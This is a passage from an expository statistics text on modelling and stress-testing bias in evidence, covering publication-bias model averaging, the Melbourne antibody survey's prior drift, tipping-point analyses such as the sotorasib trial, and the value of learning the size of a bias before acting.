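Bartoš and colleagues illustrate the method with nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense the future. The analysis lowered the probability that there was no publication bias from 50 to about 6 per cent. The next table shows how the evidence for precognition depended on which treatments of bias were included in the average.

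| Treatments of bias, besides none | Evidence for precognition |
|---|---|
| Two selection functions that ignore the direction of the effect | 98 to 1 in favour |
| Those two and four that favour positive effects | 1.9 to 1 in favour |
| All six and the two regressions | 2.1 to 1 against |

Averaging protects against a wrong selection rule only if the list also contains a better one. With the first list, a reader would have found strong evidence for precognition, which almost every scientist considers impossible. Results from the full list are less sensitive to the prior on the size of the effect. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) varied the width of that prior and found that the evidence for precognition stayed weak or absent.

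The 36-model average did best in the replication comparison partly because it was conservative. Eight of the 15 replications had found a significant effect. The method found strong evidence for two of these effects and gave inconclusive results for the other six. Of the seven effects that the replications had not confirmed, it wrongly supported one and gave inconclusive results for the rest.

Bartoš and colleagues also ran the method on simulated studies from four other teams, covering 1,620 combinations of conditions. When there was no effect, the method found strong evidence of an effect 9 per cent of the time, while an ordinary meta-analysis gave a significant result 65 per cent of the time. Its 95 per cent intervals missed their stated coverage by 17 percentage points on average. This is poor, but the ordinary intervals missed by 51. The method did worst when the simulated researchers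 p-hacked, meaning that they tried many analyses until one was significant. It overcorrected in those cases because none of its models described how p-hacking alters the results themselves.

### Who designs the simulation

The true effect is known in a simulation, but someone has to choose the conditions. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, warn that people who invent a method usually design the simulations that test it, and have an incentive to choose favourable ones. They propose shared collections of simulated data that other researchers maintain and extend. Their first collection covers publication bias. For every method in it except the 36-model average, a significant result was nearly as likely without an effect as with one. Bartoš helped to develop the 36-model average, but the simulations followed other teams' designs.

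In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) shows that a bias model's accuracy depends heavily on the simulated conditions. In one simulation, the true average effect was zero, but effects varied between studies in a skewed way, and a study's chance of publication rose gradually with its statistical power. The published effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A one-step selection model, which assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that the chance of publication jumps at a single threshold, raised this to 0.17, further from the truth. The model wrongly attributed the skew to selection in the opposite direction, estimating that nonsignificant results were more likely to be published than significant ones.

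Schimmack then simulated 5,184 combinations of conditions, some with no selection and the rest with about 70 per cent of nonsignificant results missing. Where there was selection, the step model's 95 per cent intervals for the amount of bias contained the true amount only about half the time. When effects varied little and selection followed the step the model assumes, the intervals contained the true amount 94 per cent of the time.

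An alternative called z-curve reached 97 per cent overall. It uses the significant results to estimate how often such studies should produce a significant result, and compares that rate with the share of published results that are significant. For example, if 100 studies each have a 50 per cent chance of a significant result and half the nonsignificant ones go unpublished, 50 of the 75 published results will be significant, which is 67 per cent rather than the expected 50.

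Schimmack co-invented z-curve, and he took the design of his simulations from an earlier paper that had validated z-curve's intervals. The step model's failures are still real, but the comparison favours z-curve for the reason Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe give.

### When adding covariates biased the estimate

In late 2020, researchers in Melbourne tested 4,799 blood donors for coronavirus antibodies, and 77 (1.6 per cent) were positive. To estimate the share of the city's residents with antibodies, they used the method that Gelman and Carpenter proposed after the Santa Clara survey. The method models how infection varies between groups, weights the groups to match the population, and estimates the test's error rates at the same time. The estimate fell steadily as the statisticians added postcode, socio-economic level, sex and age to the model.

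Adjusting for unrepresentative donors should change the estimate, but the estimate fell in the same way when the statisticians applied the same models to the donors alone, without weighting to the population. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by simulating surveys with a true infection rate of 1 per cent and adding one complication at a time.

- With a perfect test, adding covariates did not change the estimated infection rate.
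- With an imperfect test of known specificity, the estimates were still roughly right.
- When the model also had to estimate specificity from a few hundred validation samples, the infection rate came out too low, and more so with each added covariate.

The priors on the coefficients caused the problem. The analysts gave each coefficient a wide prior, meaning it to have little influence, but together these priors implied a prior on the overall infection rate, θ. Adding covariates unintentionally changed that implied prior. It was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100 per cent with no covariates, but with five it was concentrated near the middle, because an average over many widely scattered groups is rarely extreme.

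This change then affected the estimate of specificity. The survey measured the share of tests that were positive, but not how many of those positives were false. The validation data had three false positives in 800 samples, which constrained that number only loosely. A test with a specificity of 0.993 would produce three or fewer false positives in 800 samples about one time in five. As the model grew, its estimate of specificity fell, which raised the estimated number of false positives among the survey's 77 positives. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the correction formula gives an infection rate of 1.3 per cent if specificity is 0.996 and 1.0 per cent if it is 0.993.

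Kuh and colleagues show by simulation that the feedback lowers the estimate, which is surprising because we might expect a prior that favours higher infection rates to raise it. They do not trace the fall to a single cause.

More validation data is the most direct remedy. In the simulations, the fall was much smaller when the model had 8,000 samples to estimate specificity from. Kuh and colleagues also suggest developing priors that tighten as covariates are added, so that the implied overall rate does not drift. An analyst can check for drift before using any survey data by drawing coefficients from the priors and calculating the infection rate they imply. Kuh and colleagues also recommend building such models in layers and checking the estimate after each one. The raw share of positives is a useful comparison but not a target, because correcting for false positives should bring the estimate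 below it.

### Checks when nobody knows the truth

Most analysts have no official count or replication to compare with, but they can still test parts of a model. For example, they can check whether the program recovers parameters they already know. The analyst draws θ and φ from their priors, simulates data with the assumed selection and errors, computes the posterior, and repeats these steps many times. If the program takes 99 draws from each posterior, the true θ should be equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among them. Too many true values at both ends of the ranking show that the posteriors are too narrow, and too many at one end show that they are too high or too low.

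This check, called simulation-based calibration, can find programming mistakes and poor approximations. It cannot show that the assumed bias is the real one, because the same assumption produced the simulated data. It can also miss the kind of problem found in Melbourne, because a correctly computed posterior is right on average over its prior, and the Melbourne prior gave little weight to infection rates near 1 per cent. Kuh and colleagues found the problem by simulating surveys with a realistic rate.

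For the same reason, analysts should check how often their intervals contain the truth at particular values of the bias as well as on average. The clinic's analyst, for example, gave log ω a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.35. With unlimited tests, the 95 per cent interval always contains the true infection rate if ω is between 0.5 and 2, and never does otherwise. Averaged over the prior, the interval contains the true rate exactly 95 per cent of the time, but a reader who suspects that ω is 2.5 should know that the interval would then certainly miss it.

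Another option is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts them. This can reveal a badly shaped distribution, a missing covariate or too many parameters, but usually not selection bias, because the held-back data were collected in the same way as the rest. For example, the clinic's models with ω = 1 and ω = 2 predict the same share of positives in its next tests. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* also warns that standard predictive and coverage checks cannot reveal bias caused by selection. Predicting held-back data is a much stronger test if those data were collected differently, as with the random survey used to check England's local infection estimates.

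A small random sample can be used to test for bias directly. The clinic's two models imply infection rates of 30 and 18 per cent among all patients. If the clinic tested 100 patients chosen at random and found 18 infected, that result would be about 44 times as probable under the second model as under the first. In May 2021, the Facebook and Axios-Ipsos estimates of vaccine uptake were about 13 percentage points apart, roughly eight times the standard error of the smaller survey, so even without the CDC's count, a reader could have concluded that at least one was badly biased. The sample has to be close to random, though, and refusals can bias a small survey as easily as a large one.

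A good fit to the observed data cannot replace such a sample when the bias is not identified, because models that imply different biases can fit equally well, as they did in the Slovenian survey. The Melbourne models came close to this. As the analysts added covariates, the predicted share of positive tests stayed close to the survey's result, while the estimated share of people with antibodies kept falling.

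## Finding how much bias would change the decision

Two bias models that fit the data equally well but give different answers can still favour the same action. To check whether they do, the analyst can work backwards, as Lehmann suggested for the two coins, and look for the prior that would lead to a different action.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and can treat them all for £20 each. Treatment is worth £100 to each infected patient and nothing to the others, so treating everyone pays if more than 20 per cent are infected. Of the clinic's many tests, 30 per cent were positive, and we assume the tests make no errors. If infected patients were just as likely as others to take the test (ω = 1), 300 patients are infected and treating everyone gains £10,000. If they were three times as likely (ω = 3), only 125 are infected and treating everyone loses £7,500.

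Let p be the probability that ω is 3. The expected gain from treating everyone is

10,000(1 − p) − 7,500p

which is positive as long as p is below 4/7, or 0.57. This answers Lehmann's reversed question. Between 0.50 and 0.57, treating everyone will probably lose money, but it is still the better choice because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

### Tipping points

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst looks for the smallest bias that would change the decision. Setting θ to 0.20 in the formula for selected yes-or-no data gives

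ω = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 1.7

The clinic should treat everyone unless infected patients were more than 1.7 times as likely as others to take the test. This calculation needs no prior on ω, so people who disagree about the bias can all accept it. But someone still has to judge whether ω is likely to exceed 1.7. A person who is 95 per cent sure that ω is between 1 and 4, and uses the log-normal prior from earlier, would put the chance at 67 per cent. Averaging over a prior also takes into account how much the clinic would lose if ω were well above 1.7, which the tipping point leaves out.

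A large bias does not always change the decision. In an example from *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026), an unmeasured common cause substantially inflated a treatment's estimated cost per unit of health gained, but the recommendation stayed the same.

Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, applied this reasoning to reviews that compare many treatments at once. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, found a quick way to calculate the tipping points:

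tipping bias = lead of the best treatment / influence of the study on that lead

If drug A leads drug B by 0.10 on the log-odds scale and one study supplies a quarter of the weight in that comparison, the study's result would have to be wrong by 0.40 to change the recommendation. If two such studies share a flaw, an error of 0.20 in each is enough, so checking studies one at a time can give false reassurance.

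Phillippo and colleagues applied the method to a review of 41 treatments for social anxiety, based on 100 studies. The review favoured group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine. Changing this choice would take an error of at least 0.46 standard deviations in a single comparison, or an error of 0.67 shared by all the drug treatments. They thought the latter was probably much larger than any plausible bias. In a review of clot-dissolving drugs, by contrast, only one study had compared the favoured drug with a close rival, and an error of 0.01 on the log-odds scale in that study would have reversed the choice. When many studies may be biased in different ways, Phillippo and colleagues suggest modelling the biases instead, because tipping points for more than three biases at once are hard to display or interpret.

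### A disputed cancer trial

The CodeBreaK 200 trial compared sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, with the older drug docetaxel. Patients on sotorasib had a 34 per cent lower rate of progression or death (hazard ratio 0.66, 95 per cent interval 0.51 to 0.86). But patients knew which drug they had been assigned, and 23 of the 174 in the docetaxel group never started treatment, compared with 2 of the 171 in the sotorasib group. Most of the 23 withdrew before anyone could assess their cancer again. The main analysis assumed that their cancer would have progressed at the same rate as in similar patients who stayed.

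The FDA's *ODAC Briefing Document*, written for the agency's cancer drug advisers, reports a tipping-point analysis of 20 of these patients. If their risk of progression were at least 55 per cent lower than that of patients still in follow-up, the interval for the hazard ratio would include 1. Another 19 docetaxel patients had switched to sotorasib before independent reviewers confirmed that their cancer had progressed. When the FDA allowed for both groups, the tipping point fell to 50 per cent.

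People disagreed about whether such a difference was plausible. Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki (2023), who presented the FDA's analysis to the advisers, described it as a moderate violation of the trial's assumptions. The manufacturer, Amgen, considered the FDA's assumptions too favourable to docetaxel and presented a different tipping-point analysis. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and also found a tipping point of 55 per cent. They noted that, at that point, the patients who withdrew would have had to do better than those on sotorasib, since 0.45/0.66 is 0.68. They thought this unlikely because few other treatments were available. But the survival curve implied by this assumption did not look overly optimistic to them, and they concluded that the result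 might not be robust.

The FDA had some evidence about the patients who switched early. After their doctors judged that the cancer had progressed, these patients had a 58 per cent lower risk of death than patients who switched later. This suggests that unusually healthy patients were leaving the comparison. But the two groups together had only 46 patients, and the interval for this reduction ran from 5 to 81 per cent. These data also provide little information about the people who withdrew at the start.

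In October 2023, the advisers voted 10 to 2 that the main result could not be reliably interpreted. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) list the uneven withdrawals among the reasons, along with doubts about how the scans were read and how the trial was conducted.

The FDA's tipping point was the bias at which the result would lose statistical significance. A smaller bias might change the decision of someone who wants a large benefit, and only a larger bias would make docetaxel look equally good. As with priors, Oodally and colleagues recommend fixing the rules for choosing the range of biases before seeing the results.

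### A biased search for evidence

Political scientists often test explanations of a single event by collecting documents and interviews. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) calculate how biased the search for such evidence would have to be to change the conclusion. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether elites helped an authoritarian leader to power or weak institutions failed to stop him. Nine pieces of evidence favour the first explanation and three favour the second.

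Let θ be the share of all the evidence the researcher could have found that favours the elite explanation. That explanation implies that θ is above one half, and its rival implies that θ is one half or less. López and colleagues weight all values within each range equally and average the probability of finding nine favourable items out of twelve. The average is 0.147 for the elite explanation and 0.0071 for its rival. The ratio of these averages, the Bayes factor, is exactly 7,814/378, or about 20.67. If the two explanations were equally probable beforehand, the elite explanation now has a 95.4 per cent probability.

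López and colleagues set the rival explanation aside if this Bayes factor is at least 20 and a second, stricter one is above 1. The second Bayes factor compares the elite explanation with the rival's best case, θ = 1/2, and is 2.73 here.

Suppose the search was ω times as likely to find a favourable item as an unfavourable one. As with the clinic's tests, the chance that any item found is favourable becomes ωθ/(ωθ + 1 − θ). Replacing θ with this lowers the Bayes factor, because a biased search would find mostly favourable items even if the rival were right. At ω = 1.01 the Bayes factor is down to 20, so a search only 1 per cent more likely to find favourable items than unfavourable ones would change the decision.

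A bias this small would change the decision, but it lowers the probability of the elite explanation only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. The tipping point is so low because 20.67 was barely above the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the search would have to be about 1.25 times as likely to find favourable evidence to change the decision. The table shows how other changes affect the Bayes factor.

| Change to the analysis | Bayes factor |
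|---|---|
| None | 20.67 |
| The search was twice as likely to find favourable items | 2.9 |
| One of the nine favourable items really favours the rival | 6.5 |
| Every pair of items has a correlation of 0.02 | 13.8 |
| More weight on values of θ near one half | 7.35 |
| More weight on values of θ near 0 and 1 | 28.08 |
| One favourable document counts as ten | 2,337 |

The fifth row applies to a researcher who expects mixed evidence whichever explanation is right, and the sixth to one who expects one-sided evidence. These two researchers would make opposite decisions from the same twelve items, even if the search was unbiased.

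The last row is for a secret memo in which the elites describe their plan. If it counts as ten ordinary items, the totals become 18 to 3, and the search would have to be 2.33 times as likely to find favourable evidence to change the decision. López and colleagues designed their method to rely on counts because researchers disagree about how strong each piece of evidence is. Choosing a weight for the memo brings that disagreement back. One of the six published studies they examined, on a Norwegian benefits reform, had totals of 7 to 4 and a Bayes factor of 4.16. Counting one revealing letter as five items raised the Bayes factor to 25.04, so the conclusion depended on that choice. A study of Wikipedia had totals of 12 to 0 and a tipping point of 5.49 without giving any item extra weight.

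### Trying many priors quickly

To find the prior at which a decision changes, the analyst may have to calculate the posterior for dozens of priors, and each run of MCMC can take minutes or hours. Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, show how much time an older technique can save. The analyst runs MCMC once with a broad prior and then reweights the draws. For a different prior, draw m gets the weight

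w_m ∝ new prior at draw m / old prior at draw m

The likelihood is the same under both priors, so it cancels. A draw with ω = 3 counts double if the new prior makes that value twice as probable as the old one did.

Ohigashi and Sugasawa tested this on a meta-analysis model in which the probability that a study is biased has its own prior. Verde and Rosner (2025) presented the model in *A Bias‐Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality* and applied it to studies of high blood pressure and severe Covid-19. Their combined odds ratio differed depending on whether the prior expected a third or about four fifths of the studies to be biased. Ohigashi and Sugasawa tried 54 priors, with expected shares of biased studies from 20 to 90 per cent. Running MCMC for each took 295.6 minutes, while one run with reweighting took 8.6 minutes and gave similar results.

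Another analysis used 91 priors for how far a cancer trial should rely on patients from outside the trial. The full calculation took 202 minutes and put the tipping point at 0.25 on the scale used in the analysis. Reweighting took 1 minute and put it at 0.26.

Reweighting fails if the first run has few draws where the new prior puts most of its probability. To check for this, the analyst can scale the weights to add up to one and calculate the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four draws with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are equivalent to about two equally weighted draws. In the meta-analysis, the effective sample size fell from 240,000 to 22,510 for the most extreme prior, which was still ample. Ohigashi and Sugasawa advise running MCMC again when the effective sample size is too small or the result is close to the point where the decision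 changes.

### When to study the bias before acting

The clinic could also find out what ω is before deciding whether to treat everyone. If ω is 1, it treats everyone and gains £10,000, and if ω is 3, it does nothing and avoids the loss.

| Probability that ω = 3 | Best choice now | Expected gain now | Expected gain after learning ω | Value of learning ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Treat everyone | £8,250 | £9,000 | £750 |
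| 0.50 | Treat everyone | £1,250 | £5,000 | £3,750 |
| 0.57 | Either | £0 | £4,290 | £4,290 |
| 0.90 | Do nothing | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

Learning ω is worth most at the tipping prior, where the clinic has no reason to prefer either choice. If treatment cost only £10 a patient, treating everyone would pay even with ω = 3, and learning ω would be worth nothing. In general,

value of learning φ = average over φ of the best expected gain once φ is known − best expected gain now

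*Value of Information* (2017) calls this the expected value of partial perfect information. No study that informs the clinic only about ω can be worth more than this.

A real study would leave some doubt about ω. Suppose ω is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the clinic tests 20 patients chosen at random. It should treat everyone if at least four of the 20 are infected. Allowing for the chance that the sample is misleading, the expected gain from this plan is about £3,580, which is £2,330 more than from acting now. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) states the usual rule that data are worth obtaining only if their expected value exceeds their cost. Here the cost should include any harm to patients who wait for treatment.

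Another thousand routine tests would have no value for this clinic, because it already knows what share of them will be positive. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) similarly shows that the value of new observational data falls as confounding increases.

### Discarding flawed studies or modelling them

Lehmann argues that a badly designed or only partly relevant study may still contain information that affects the decision. He therefore objects to the advice in some guides to reading medical research, which tell physicians to reject a study if it fails any item on a list of requirements. He would first model the study's biases and calculate the posterior. If the posterior is close to the prior, the data add little once the biases are accounted for, and the study is in effect excluded.

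Sterne's figures for trials in which doctors could foresee the next treatment show the difference this makes. Suppose a small, sound trial has a variance of 0.20 on the log-odds scale, and a large trial with this flaw has a variance of 0.01. An analyst who ignores the flaw gives the large trial 95 per cent of the weight. Adding the uncertainty about its bias raises its variance to about 0.33 and lowers its weight to 38 per cent. Discarding the large trial gives it no weight, which is equivalent to assuming that its bias could be of any size. Compared with discarding it, keeping it and correcting for its bias reduces the standard error of the combined result from 0.45 to 0.35.

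Lehmann acknowledges that his approach requires more computation. Computers have since made that less of an obstacle, but the approach also requires many judgements. The analyst has to model a study's biases in full before finding out that the study adds nothing, so much of the effort goes into the least useful studies. Automatic corrections also rely on assumptions. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes an earlier model by Verde that can identify the bias only by assuming that the biases in all the studies have a common average.

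Exclusion rules also leave less room for manipulation. US regulations require evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" trials, with measures to keep the groups comparable and reliable methods of assessing patients. In the sotorasib case, the FDA asked its advisers whether they could rely on the result, rather than asking them to agree on a correction. A company has a strong reason to prevent uneven withdrawals if they could get the whole trial excluded, but less reason if it expects to negotiate a correction afterwards using experts and priors it chose.

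But a strict rule treats a trial that barely passes as sound and one that barely fails as worthless, and people can still disagree about whether a trial passes. The rule also leaves little evidence to use when there are few good studies, as Eddy and his colleagues found. A regulator could reasonably exclude flawed trials when companies can run better ones, but a physician who has to treat a patient today may do better to keep the flawed trials and model their biases.

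Tipping points can show when this choice does not matter. In the review of clot-dissolving drugs, Phillippo and colleagues found that for seven of the 14 studies, no plausible error in that study alone would change the recommended drug. Reviewers could therefore skip debating whether to exclude any one of those seven and concentrate on the studies that could change the recommendation.
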